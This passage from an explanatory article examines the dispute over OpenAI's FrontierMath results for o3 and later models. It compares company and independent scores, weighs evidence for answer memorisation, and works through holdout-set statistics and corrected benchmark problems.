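OpenAI never released the exact model it tested in December 2024, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test. The later evidence comes from related models: o3-mini (a smaller model released in January 2025), the public version of o3 (released in April), and their successors.

### The o3-mini scores

On 31 January 2025, about a week after Epoch's clarification, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini and reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, using a Python tool and its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI called the numbers provisional. Epoch then tested the model with its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and sets its limits during a test, and found that it solved 11%.

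The results by tier didn't match either. OpenAI reported over 28% on Tier 3, barely below the overall score, whereas Epoch found that o3-mini on a medium setting did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. The small gap in OpenAI's results could be a sign of memorisation, because the answer to a hard problem is no harder to memorise than the answer to an easy one. It could also mean that many supposedly hard problems were easy for a model that could use Python.

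Matolcsi (2025), in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, preferred an innocent explanation. Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medallist, had tried o3-mini on Hungarian school competition problems through the ordinary chat interface and judged it somewhat worse than he had been in 9th grade. As far as he knew, it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem. Yet when OpenAI announced the 25% score, Glazer had predicted to him that o3 would "crush the IMO". FrontierMath is graded automatically, so its answers must be numbers or similar expressions. Matolcsi suspected that such problems often reward careful calculation more than the creativity that proofs require. If so, OpenAI's scores could be genuine but still a poor guide to how good its models were at mathematics.

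Olli Järviniemi, a contributor who wrote one of the published sample problems, largely agreed. He added that some problems were easier to guess than others, since he had treated "guessproofness" as a critical constraint and Daniel Litt, by Litt's own account, had not fully absorbed it. But he was frustrated that two organisations could report 32% and 11% for the same model on the same benchmark. He also thought OpenAI was "likely (at least indirectly) hill-climbing" on FrontierMath.

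Järviniemi gave no evidence for the hill-climbing and did not explain what he meant by "indirectly". He may have meant that a company could favour research methods that raise its score without ever tuning a model on the problems. In a note of 15 March, he attributed most of the gap to OpenAI testing its best internal version while Epoch tested the public one, and he did not present hill-climbing as the cause.

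He took that explanation from Glazer, who had replied in the same discussion. Glazer said OpenAI had announced two different scores for each of o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's 11% was close to the lower score for o3-mini. Epoch didn't know how OpenAI had produced the higher scores. Glazer's guesses included extreme computing power, tools, a better scaffold and majority voting, which means asking a model the same question many times and taking its most common answer. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the higher score from the model.

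Glazer also had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring o3-mini run, the text the model wrote as it worked. In these extremely long traces, the model challenged its own reasoning, caught many of its errors and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. A model that had memorised the answers would have little need to do this, so the traces are good evidence that o3-mini worked out at least some of its answers. They are weaker evidence about o3, which is a different model. They also don't help show whether OpenAI engaged in hill-climbing, because a model tuned on the problems would reason in much the same way.

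### The released o3

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The model solved about 10% of the problems. Several headlines treated this as refuting OpenAI's 25% score, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that it matched the lower score in OpenAI's December announcement. One early reader of OpenAI's chart had estimated that lower score at about 7%. Scores in this range typically vary by about 2 points by chance, so that estimate is compatible with Epoch's result. Nobody outside OpenAI has reproduced the 25% score.

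Epoch's score was lower partly because it tested a different model. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC puzzles. The released o3 had less test-time compute than December's model, and OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other products. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, also reported OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the model for speed.

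ARC Prize tested both the December and released versions of o3 on its puzzles. The December version scored 76% with low compute and 88% with high compute, while the released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. The drop was therefore not limited to FrontierMath, whose answers OpenAI held. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC dataset and had not directly trained the released one on it.

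Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful scaffold or more test-time compute, and noted that the problems had changed from the 180 OpenAI used to the 290 Epoch used. That change can't account for the whole gap. The released o3 scored 10%, which is about 29 of the 290 problems. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, it would have scored 16% on that set. Adding the ten problems that Epoch had since made public, and assuming o3 solved them all, would raise the score only to 22%.

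Computing power could account for more. Until November 2025, Epoch limited each model to about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) per problem. It then raised the limit tenfold because models increasingly reached it. The higher limit raised the score of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, only from 25% to 29%, but repeated attempts can make a much bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, solved 27% in one run and 49% at least once in 16.

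The gap between o3's two December scores could have arisen this way without any misuse of the answers. But a score that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds is generous, because someone who knows the answer has to pick out the successful attempt. Majority voting doesn't require knowing the answer and usually raises the score less. OpenAI didn't make clear in its announcement which method, if either, it had used.

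The low December score is also some evidence against memorisation. Recalling a memorised answer takes little computation, so if OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the solutions, the model should have done well even with little computing power, but it scored 10% or less. The score doesn't rule out a smaller leak or a high-compute setup that OpenAI had tuned on FrontierMath.

### Scores on the withheld problems

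A more direct check would compare o3's results on the problems shared with OpenAI and those withheld from it (the holdout set), but Epoch has published no such comparison for December's o3. OpenAI's run could not provide one because none of its 180 problems were in the holdout set. Järviniemi noted in March 2025 that results on the withheld problems did not seem to be public, and Epoch does not appear to have published them for the released o3 either.

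It would have taken a large difference to settle the matter. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems that its developer has seen and 10% of 50 that it hasn't. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The 15-point gap is then about three standard errors, which would be hard to dismiss as luck. If the model solved 20% of the unseen problems instead, the gap would be 5 points and the standard error about 6, so nobody could distinguish a small unfair advantage from noise. With these numbers, the gap has to reach about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

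Epoch AI has published comparisons for three later OpenAI models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
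| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Epoch reported "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. The Tier 4 check is stricter than the check on Tiers 1 to 3 because Epoch withheld the statements of those 20 problems as well as their solutions.

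However, the models did better on the withheld problems by a suspiciously large margin. By an exact test, chance would produce a gap as big as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time, and one as big as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7% of the time. The simplest explanation is that the 20 withheld problems are easier. If so, that difference could hide a benefit that OpenAI's models got from its access to the other 28. Testing a rival company's model on both groups would help to settle this, since a model from a company without access should do better on the withheld problems only if they are easier. Epoch did not include that comparison in its posts.

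Tiers 1 to 3 offer a fairer comparison, because Epoch said it would choose the withheld solutions at random in those tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points lower on the problems whose solutions were withheld, the direction a critic would expect. But the standard error is about 7.5 points, and Epoch rightly said the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with no advantage or with one of 20 points.

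Epoch came across a different kind of check when GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry. Hass suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. Memorising the answer to the original would not have helped with the new version. But this is only one problem, and the model came out about a year after the first o3 announcement.

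### Corrected problems and higher scores

The errors that Epoch corrected in June 2026 also affect the old scores. Epoch had already fixed mistakes in two of its public problems. In early 2025, Matolcsi noticed in five minutes that a formula in Järviniemi's sample problem made no sense as written, and apparently nobody had reported it in the four months since publication. In the other problem, which Epoch fixed in January 2026, several models had correctly answered the question as Epoch worded it, but the answer key was for the question Epoch had meant to ask.

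Mistakes like these usually lower a model's score, because the model gets no credit for a correct answer that differs from the official one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board once Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The December figure for o3 may therefore have understated what the model could do. If, for example, a third of the 180 problems had been impossible to get right, o3's 45 or so correct answers would have come from 120 sound problems, a success rate of about 38%. Finding the real correction would require running the old model again.

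Wrong official answers can also help detect memorisation. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key may have trained on it, since it would be unlikely to reach that answer independently. Epoch did not mention such a check when it released the corrected version, but it did say that the ranking of models stayed similar. If OpenAI's recent models had depended heavily on memorised answers, correcting so many problems would probably have lowered their ranking, unless OpenAI had already trained them on the corrections.

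Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new ranking with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 75% on Tier 4, with both models on Epoch's standard scaffold. Epoch has disclosed no access like OpenAI's for Anthropic or any other developer. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in 2025 and gave Epoch computing credits, but Epoch says it signed no secrecy agreement and publishes results whatever they are. Fable 5's scores show that a model can solve most of FrontierMath without its developer having the solutions, but not how OpenAI got 25% with a much weaker model in 2024.

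OpenAI has since passed Fable 5 on the hardest tier. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the September 2026 model a Tier 4 score of 98%. That month the model also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese-language report 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). To score 98%, GPT-6 Astra must have solved nearly all the problems withheld from OpenAI, so access to the other problems can't explain much of its result.

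Epoch's newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that nobody had solved when Epoch added them, so Epoch had no solutions to share. Epoch owns the benchmark outright and sells access to the programs that check proposed answers. It has promised every buyer the same terms, though OpenAI is the only company to have bought access so far.
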